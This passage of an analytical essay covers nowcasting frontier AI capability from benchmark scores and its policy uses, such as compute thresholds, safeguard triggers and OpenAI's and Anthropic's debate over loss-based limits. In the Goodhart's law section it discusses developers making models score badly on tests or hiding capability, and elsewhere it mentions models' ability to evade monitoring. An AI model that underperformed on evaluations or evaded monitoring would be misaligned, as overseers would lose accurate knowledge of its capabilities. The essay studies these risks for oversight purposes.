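A single large training run can raise the frontier by several points, whereas GDP changes a little every month. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues gave the noise in each indicator fat tails, so that an extreme figure counts for less. The combined model needs fat tails on $u_t$ as well, to allow for jumps in the frontier, but this makes a surprising score harder to interpret. Suppose the nowcast expects a new AI model to be at 164 and its first score implies 174. The extra ten points could be a real jump or a fault in the test. Until evaluators run a different kind of test, the estimate should have two peaks, one near 164 and one near 174, because the average, 169, describes neither possibility.

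Indicators also fall out of use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) judges how informative a benchmark is by the spread of scores among models of the same period, and calls the changing set of useful tests a "moving battery". A filter can skip a retired benchmark as easily as a late one, but the estimated factor then depends on different tasks each year, so part of its movement may reflect the change of tests.

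*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each version of a revised benchmark as a separate test with its own slope and difficulty. It counts a revision as a new version when more than half of the models scored both before and after it have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. This prevents a revision from looking like progress, but each new version breaks a link between old and new models.

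The last difference is the shortage of data. Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models has only four entries from September 2024 to April 2025. The modeller has to estimate the usual size of a monthly shock and the drift in the pace from data this sparse. A *hierarchical* model helps by letting sparse series borrow information from fuller ones. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes such a framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same idea to the slopes and noise levels of benchmarks, so the estimated slope of a new benchmark with few scores starts close to the typical one. Borrowing works less well for unusual benchmarks, which may be the most informative kind.

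### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, although the pace is close to the real one. The level starts at 160 with a standard deviation of 2. The pace is 1.3 points a month, and the monthly shock has a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the pace is known exactly and every error is normal and independent.

No results arrive for three months. The estimated level rises by 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 points, and its variance grows from 4 to 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, so the nowcast is 163.9 ± 2.6. Evaluators then test a new frontier model on two benchmarks, and the modeller converts each score into ECI points and applies the usual Kalman weights.

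| Step | Evidence | Weight | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 160.0 ± 2.0 |
| Three months without results | | | 163.9 ± 2.6 |
| Nearly saturated benchmark | 168 ± 4.4 | 0.27 | 165.0 ± 2.3 |
| Unsaturated benchmark | 166 ± 1.9 | 0.59 | 165.6 ± 1.5 |

The nearly saturated benchmark gives the higher reading, but that reading is so imprecise that it moves the nowcast by only 1.1 points. The unsaturated benchmark reduces the uncertainty far more.

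In practice the pace is uncertain as well. If it had a standard deviation of 0.3 points a month, the uncertainty after three months would be 2.8 points instead of 2.6. Both benchmark results were higher than expected, so the filter would also raise its estimate of the pace. The increase would be small, from 1.3 to about 1.36 points a month, because two good results are much weaker evidence of an acceleration than of a higher level.

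This estimate describes the tested model. An estimate for the best internal model must also include any progress since the developer finished the tested one. Two more months at the same pace would put the best internal model at 168.2 ± 2.0.

### When the errors are not independent

Suppose both benchmarks consist of programming tasks that developers train for, so both are wrong by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Including this shared error, in addition to the separate noise of 4.4 and 1.9 points, changes the final nowcast from 165.6 ± 1.5 to 165.1 ± 1.9.

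A modeller who ignored the shared error would still publish 165.6 ± 1.5, but the estimate's typical error would be 2.0, so the band would contain the true level only 53% of the time instead of the intended 68%.

Adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes the problem worse. The next table again starts from 163.9 ± 2.6, but uses one, four or ten unsaturated benchmarks instead of the two above.

| Number of benchmarks | Error reported if the modeller ignores the shared part | Actual error of that estimate | Error if the modeller allows for it |
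|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With ten benchmarks, the reported error is less than a third of the actual one. A milder version of this problem can arise just from how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in their method, although the questions would be the same.

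Ideally, a modeller would estimate the shared errors from the data, by checking whether models that do unexpectedly well on one benchmark also do so on similar ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds its own capability scale, could not do this because too few pairs of benchmarks have models in common.

*The Price of Intelligence* also reports its smallest standard errors for the most capable models, with a median of 0.084 in the top fifth compared with 0.187 in the bottom fifth. This seems to contradict the concern about saturation. The errors are smaller because laboratories and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. If the benchmarks' errors are not independent, some of this precision is false, as in the table.

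The practical remedy is to add a shared error term for each group of related benchmarks, each evaluator and each developer. The modeller would have to set the sizes of these terms largely by judgement, and so should publish the nowcast under several values.

### What published intervals include

Existing measures come with intervals of different kinds, and a modeller cannot simply enter them as noise.

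| Interval | Includes | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Current ECI, 90% | Scatter in the scores; uncertain slopes and difficulties | Errors shared by benchmarks; a wrong formula; targeted training |
| Original version of the ECI | How far a value can move before the fit worsens by 5% | Any stated probability |
| METR time horizon, 95% | Chance in the choice of tasks and in repeated runs | Errors in the human times; the choice of curve |
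| METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 95% | Scatter in the scores | The choice of method |

Sources of error that an interval leaves out can matter even when the interval is wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An error in the human completion times could still shift that whole interval.

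The first three intervals also describe a model on the day it was tested, so they don't allow for progress since then. In the invented example, that progress raised the variance from 4 to 7 in three months. A nowcast should therefore have a wider band than the index it uses, unless it adds independent evidence.

### An audit of the evidence

The combined model needs different kinds of evidence on the same AI systems, but in the August 2026 audit described earlier, Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of 62 systems. A modeller can't treat the gaps as random, because they reflect choices by developers and METR.

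The audit also tested the links between successive benchmarks. The slope of 1.206 between METR's two versions of the time horizon does not depend on any single system, since leaving out each in turn gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. But a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and detecting one of 10% would take about 31 systems. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to lower the estimated slope, so the true slope could be larger.

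The link between two benchmarks also depends heavily on the choice of scale. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. The slope between the two was 0.98 with the logistic curve, which suggests a simple shift in difficulty, but 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with the logarithms of the scores. The logistic curve is a sensible choice for scores between 0 and 100%, but six systems are too few to establish that it is the right one.

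The evidence comes from few sources as well. METR's programme supplied 73% of the 71 quantitative findings, and only six of the 71 appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Costa measured the concentration by summing the squares of each source's share of the findings, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the 16 sources are about as concentrated as two sources of equal size.

Companies' private records are probably fuller, but outsiders can't use them. Costa proposes, among other things, that evaluators keep a panel of open-weight models and run all of them on every new test. This would help with several of the problems. The models would remain available, their compute is easier to estimate than that of closed models, and each new benchmark would have a link to the old ones from its first day. The panel would be less informative about the frontier, because the best open-weight models trail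 the closed ones.

### How to score a nowcast without an official figure

A modeller who cannot observe capability can still predict things that other people will observe. The forecast should be a full probability distribution, published before the result is known. A *proper scoring rule* grades such forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected grade by reporting what they really believe. One example is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. Just before the first GDP release, the model of Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had an average log score of −1.80, compared with −2.13 for a plain factor model, so it typically gave the actual figure about 1.4 times as much density.

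A nowcast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line from September 2024, which they chose as the worst case because reasoning models were just arriving. The line only slightly underpredicted the following year's scores. A complicated model doesn't justify its extra assumptions if it can't predict more accurately than such a line over several releases.

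The quickest test is to predict scores on withheld benchmarks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 AI models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model with one general ability and a few narrower ones to 55 of the AI models. They then used a small number of answers from each of the other ten to predict its scores on tasks it had not attempted, with a program choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The average error across 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. A version that also took the cost of questions into account reached an average error of 7 points with 85% less text to process.

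This is good evidence that AI abilities have a common component. It also suggests that a modeller could cheaply get a rough estimate of a new model's ability on the day of its release. An error of 7 points on a benchmark like ARC-AGI corresponds to about 1.3 ECI points when the expected score is 50%, but about 7 when it is 95%.

However, the study does not test a nowcast. Krumdick and colleagues divided the AI models at random, so the fitting data usually included models as strong as those they were predicting, whereas a nowcaster has to predict models stronger than any in the data. They also knew how hard each question was from the results of the 55 models other than the ten test models, and nobody has that information about a new benchmark. Most of the tasks were short and had clear right answers. The main analysis left out reasoning models, but a follow-up with one of them, Claude Sonnet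 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy on a small set of tasks.

A stricter version would split the data by date, fitting the model to everything published before a given month and predicting the next frontier model's scores. It should also hold out whole groups of related tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's data, because a task is too easy to predict when the fitting data include a near copy of it. The new curves in their study clearly improved predictions overall, but for most of the 26 AI models, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

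Future benchmark scores have a more serious weakness as a test, because they can share the nowcast's errors. In the example with a shared error of 2 points, a modeller who ignored that error would expect to miss the next benchmark of the same kind by about 2.4 points. The typical miss would be about 2.5 points, because the new benchmark would be wrong in the same direction as the nowcast. The model would appear well calibrated, even though its estimate of capability was nearly 40% less accurate than stated.

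A benchmark free of the shared error would do better, but testing would still be slow. The typical miss would be 2.8 points instead of 2.4, and confirming a difference that small would take nearly 200 independent forecasts. At one frontier model a month, that is more than 16 years, and testing each model on several similar benchmarks would not shorten the wait by much. For comparison, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had 80 quarters to test their model of GDP.

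Later outcomes are more useful because their errors have different causes from those in the benchmarks. A modeller could use the nowcast to predict, in advance, the result of METR's next experiment on how much a new model speeds up researchers, or the share of AI-written code that project maintainers accept. If the nowcast kept rising while these outcomes barely moved, the benchmarks would probably be measuring something narrower than intended. Such studies are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, so a few a year could reveal a large error shared by the benchmarks but not a small one.

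## What policymakers and developers could use it for

The fifth premise is that a nowcast comes early enough, and is precise enough, to change a decision. How precise it must be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $F$ be the cost of acting when there was no need (a false alarm) and $M$ the cost of failing to act when there was one (a miss). If $p$ is the probability that action is needed, acting costs less on average when

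$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, it is better to act at any probability above 20%. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the probability has to exceed 80%.

| Decision | What the nowcast has to estimate | Speed | Precision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a legal threshold | Capability that a given amount of compute buys | Yearly | Within a factor of two in compute | Paperwork for harmless models | A dangerous model escapes the law |
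| Triggering safeguards | A specific ability of one internal model | Days | One or two months of progress | A delayed product | A dangerous model in use without protection |
| Limiting the pace | The best internal model at each company | Weeks | Enough to rank companies fairly | A needless halt, and less trust in the limit | A company passes the limit unnoticed |
| Judging a gap | The difference between two groups' best models | Quarterly | One or two months | Needless controls, or a race against a rival who is far behind | Reliance on a lead that no longer exists |

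### Legal thresholds for frontier models

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. A California State Assembly analysis describes their main extra duty as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can change that threshold,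 and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

California's compute threshold already excludes some highly capable models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic itself probably still falls under the law, since Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks its largest models used more than $10^{26}$ operations.

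The gap will widen if the threshold stays fixed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a static threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering weaker old ones, and puts the doubling time of efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations will achieve in two years what $10^{26}$ achieve today. If efficiency triples every year, $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ will be enough.

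By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions, according to the State of California. Its recommendation will depend on the purpose of the law, which measurement can't settle. The threshold should fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but rise as compute gets cheaper if it is meant to cover only the few leading developers. In Orrick's account, the second concern is the reason for the annual review.

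Once the legislature has chosen, an annual review needs an estimate of how much compute a given capability takes, and that estimate can be several months old. The obstacle is missing compute figures, which a faster nowcast would not supply. Replacing compute with a capability score would create another problem, because SB 53 applies once a developer has started training a frontier model. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but nobody can test a model before it exists. The simplest improvement is to keep compute as the first trigger and add a capability score to cover efficient models after training. Legislators can set both thresholds low, since a false alarm mainly means that a developer has to publish a document.

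### Triggering safeguards

In their safety frameworks, developers name capabilities that would be too dangerous without stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can test for this by having novices work through a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, argued in a call for research proposals that such "if-then" commitments rely on accurate evaluations, which were not on track to be good enough.

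A nowcast of general capability can help decide when to run such a test, but it cannot replace one, because two models with the same index score can differ greatly in biology. Suppose experience suggests that danger begins around an index score of 175, and a company's latest tested model scores 169 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that capability grows by 1.36 points a month, the recent pace of the ECI, with monthly shocks of 1 point.

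| Months from now | Nowcast | Probability of being above 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170.4 ± 2.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 171.7 ± 2.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 173.1 ± 2.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 174.4 ± 2.8 | 42% |

The central estimate reaches 175 after four and a half months, but a company that considers a missed danger four times as bad as an unnecessary round of tests should run the tests after three months. An unnecessary test does far less harm than an unnecessary halt, so a rough nowcast is most useful for deciding when to test.

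Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is harder to apply, because it concerns the pace of capability and meeting it leads to more than a round of tests. METR's interval for the acceleration, from 1.5 to 2.8, implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of two, before any allowance for the choice of method. Two companies with this estimate could reasonably act differently if one thought a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm and the other thought they were equally bad. Specifying in the framework the probability at which the company will act would remove much of this discretion.

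Outsiders also cannot easily check the score itself. According to third-party notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic's internal index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its link to public data is too sparse to compare its scores directly with Epoch AI's.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In a November essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not give a level or a date for the first limit. A week after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits that evolve as safety improves,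 with developers required to show adequate safeguards at each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argued that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, while shared rules would let each company know what the others had to do.

Pachocki does hint at the level in the essay, where he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI's loss had reached 0.76 by late 2026. At the pace METR measured since February, it would fall to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the average pace since GPT-4, the same decline would take between a year and a half and two years. Companies negotiating a limit would need to know which pace to expect.

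The best argument for loss is that nobody has to guess what a model will be able to do. A benchmark can reveal only abilities that somebody thought to test, and Pachocki warns that the next important abilities may not be among them. Loss also has no ceiling, and a developer can measure it before training the model to act as an agent. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute because it reflects better methods as well as more hardware. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

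### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

The other objections concern how developers would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarises Kaplan's argument that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A company that obeyed the limit honestly would still have a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that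 faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track loss alongside capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These added measures cover more of the danger, but they bring back the problems of saturation and scale that loss avoids.

The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also asked for "other measurements" and Kaplan wants to keep publishing loss. If a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak, then a low loss is a good reason to run further tests, and skipping them because the loss is high would be a mistake. A limit could use loss as an early trigger for further testing, with permission to continue depending on the results of tests on the finished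 model.

Neither yardstick deals with progress in methods. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train, then move quickly once it ended. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on computing power or a delay before deployment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation. Faisal describes a related proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a California bill, SB 27, introduced on 7 December, that would impose such a delay and could lead to limits on capability itself, which the state would adjust over time. A delay needs much less measurement than a limit on capability, because it requires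 establishing when training ended and whether the model is ahead of earlier ones, but not by how much.

### Goodhart's law

Kaplan's objections about gaming are a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical relation to break down once someone uses it to control the people whose behaviour produced it. Loss and capability have moved together partly because every developer wanted the lowest loss it could get, as a step towards a better product. A limit based on loss would give a developer close to it a reason to want a higher loss.

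The developer could keep the kind of code the test uses out of its training data. It could also change its tokenizer. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If Anthropic's produced 20% more tokens, a model with a loss of 0.84 on OpenAI's tokens would appear to have a loss of 0.70 and would have to stop, while a company that switched to longer tokens could continue for longer. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are probably right, but the adjustment deals with only one method of gaming.

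The nowcast would become least accurate when the limit began to matter. At roughly 3.6 index points for each 0.01 of loss, a company that raised its measured loss by 0.02 without weakening its model would hide about 7 points, or six months of progress at 15 points a year.

Kaplan's preferred measures can also be gamed. A limit on the ECI would give companies a reason to score badly, which they could do by giving the model fewer tools or a smaller budget during the tests. The usual worry about benchmarks is the opposite, that scores are inflated. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, he and Stein-Perlman disagree about which measure would be harder to game. Davidmanheim considers pretraining loss harder to distort than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset.

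GDP nowcasts face less of this problem because the data come from thousands of shops and factories, which gain nothing by moving the estimate and have little influence individually. Official statistics can still be manipulated once a rule depends on them. EU countries are supposed to keep government deficits below 3% of GDP, and in October 2009 Greece raised its figure for that year's planned deficit from 3.7% to 12.5%. A limit on frontier AI would be more like the deficit rule than a GDP nowcast, because a handful of companies would both supply the data and face the consequences.

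### Decisions based on figures that later change

Even figures produced in good faith can mislead a policymaker who relies on their first version. The economist Athanasios Orphanides studied this problem for the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Central banks cannot observe what the economy could produce, so they have to estimate it from a trend.

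In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Orphanides rebuilt the figures American officials had when they made their decisions and fed them into a standard rule for setting interest rates. The rule's recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data. In later work on the 1970s, he argued that officials had greatly overestimated the slack in the economy. Productivity growth had slowed, but they still projected the old trend and mistook the shortfall for a slump, so they set interest rates too low and inflation rose. Under the usual version of the rule, each percentage point of the output gap changes the interest rate by half a point, so officials who believe the gap is −6% when it is really −1% will set the rate 2.5 points too low.

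Orphanides and Simon van Norden found in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002) that revisions were about as large as the output gap itself. Most of the revisions came from uncertainty about the trend at the end of the series rather than corrections to the published data, so better data collection would have removed only part of the error. A rule that triggers action when AI progress is twice its normal pace has the same weakness. Analysts can estimate the normal and current pace well only after several more years of data, and the choice of baseline alone changed OpenAI's apparent acceleration from 1.4 times to 6 times.

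One remedy is a rule that does not depend on an estimate of the level. Orphanides and John Williams studied rules in which the central bank changes the interest rate in response to inflation and changes in unemployment. A constant error in the estimated normal rate of unemployment would not affect such rules. A limit on AI could work similarly if it applied to the gain over a named older model. Evaluators would run both models on the same tasks in the same week. Errors common to both models would cancel, but errors that grow from one generation to the next, such as those caused by increasing preparation for the tests, would not.

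Another approach is to make the response gradual. A 20% probability of having passed a limit could lead to extra tests, 50% to a delay in internal use, and 80% to a halt in training. A revision of two or three points would then usually move a company by one step at most, whereas with a single threshold it would either change nothing or switch the whole response on or off. The rule should also specify which vintage of the estimate counts, so that a company isn't penalized for a decision that was correct on the figures it had, and gains nothing by waiting for better ones.

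Uncertainty about AI capabilities is a poor reason for policymakers to respond less when missing a danger could be catastrophic, because greater uncertainty also raises the chance that capabilities have already passed the danger point. Economists often advise responding less when an estimate is uncertain. That advice is sensible for interest rates, where moving too far does about as much harm as not moving far enough.

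### Gaps between countries and between open and closed models

Governments use estimates of who is ahead to decide on export controls and to judge how far domestic companies can slow down without losing the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues, as part of its case for pacing, that coordination need not sacrifice the American lead. Whether that is true depends partly on how large the lead is.

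Suppose the best models of two countries each have an index score with a standard error of 2 points, and the leader appears to be seven months ahead. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, or about two months at the recent pace, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from about three months to eleven. That is precise enough to rule out claims that the countries are level or that one is years behind. It is less useful to an official considering a six-month delay, because the chance that the lead exceeds six months is only about two in three. The official also could not tell from these figures whether a new export rule had widened the gap by two months.

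The unit used to report a lag also matters. At 1.36 points a month, a seven-month lag is a difference of 9.5 points. If both countries doubled their pace, the same lag would be 19 points, so the follower would appear to be falling behind in points but not in months. Months are better for deciding how long a pause could last, and points are better for judging how much more the leader's models can do.

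Comparisons between open-weight and closed models have the same statistical error, and published gaps probably understate the distance to the real frontier because they leave out closed developers' internal models. Even so, the time until dangerous abilities spread may be getting shorter. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, $10^{26}$ operations would take about 32,000 chips, a small cluster by the standards of the largest developers. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring very large clusters would miss training runs of this size. The useful estimate for such agreements is the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a given capability level, which a nowcast of the frontier does not provide.

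### Who should produce the nowcast

| Producer | Independence | Access to confidential data | Duty to publish revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Strong where the law protects it | Could have legal powers, but would need new ones for AI | Established practice, on a public calendar |
| AI safety institute | Separate from companies, but open to pressure from government | Mostly through voluntary agreements | None unless its mandate includes one |
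| Non-profit | Free of government, but reliant on donors and on companies' cooperation | By agreement, and companies can redact the results | By choice |
| Developer | Weak, since it would be measuring itself | Complete for its own models, none for its rivals' | None unless the law requires it |

Non-profits have been the quickest to analyze new data. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, published their analysis of OpenAI's loss data two days after the data came out. But METR depends on what companies choose to release and on what they redact, as with its report on Anthropic.

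Developers have begun to publish more. Anthropic has released figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It plans to have several outside organisations monitor these figures. Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The arrangement would be more secure with a legal basis, because a company can otherwise stop inviting evaluators.

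GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a step in that direction, since companies disclose their own evidence and public bodies can verify it. The report presents this as a way out of the dilemma that acting early risks locking in bad policies while acting late leaves society exposed. A nowcast would need more than the law now requires, especially when each company finished each model and how the model tested at that time.

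The US Census Bureau offers a model for collecting such data. It can compel companies to answer its economic census, but the law forbids it from sharing an individual company's answers with regulators, so companies have little to gain by misreporting. The same protection would prevent regulators from using the data to enforce a limit on a particular company, because they would need the figures that the bureau has to keep secret.

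Checking individual companies and estimating the industry's overall level are best kept separate. Embedded evaluators, answering to a regulator, could check whether each company is within its limits. A statistical agency could collect a separate confidential return from every developer and publish only a nowcast for the industry, on fixed dates, with its past errors and revisions. The agency would need to hire or borrow people who can run the tests, most likely from an AI safety institute. It would also have to publish with care, because there are so few leading companies that a sudden jump in the industry figure might reveal one company's secret model.
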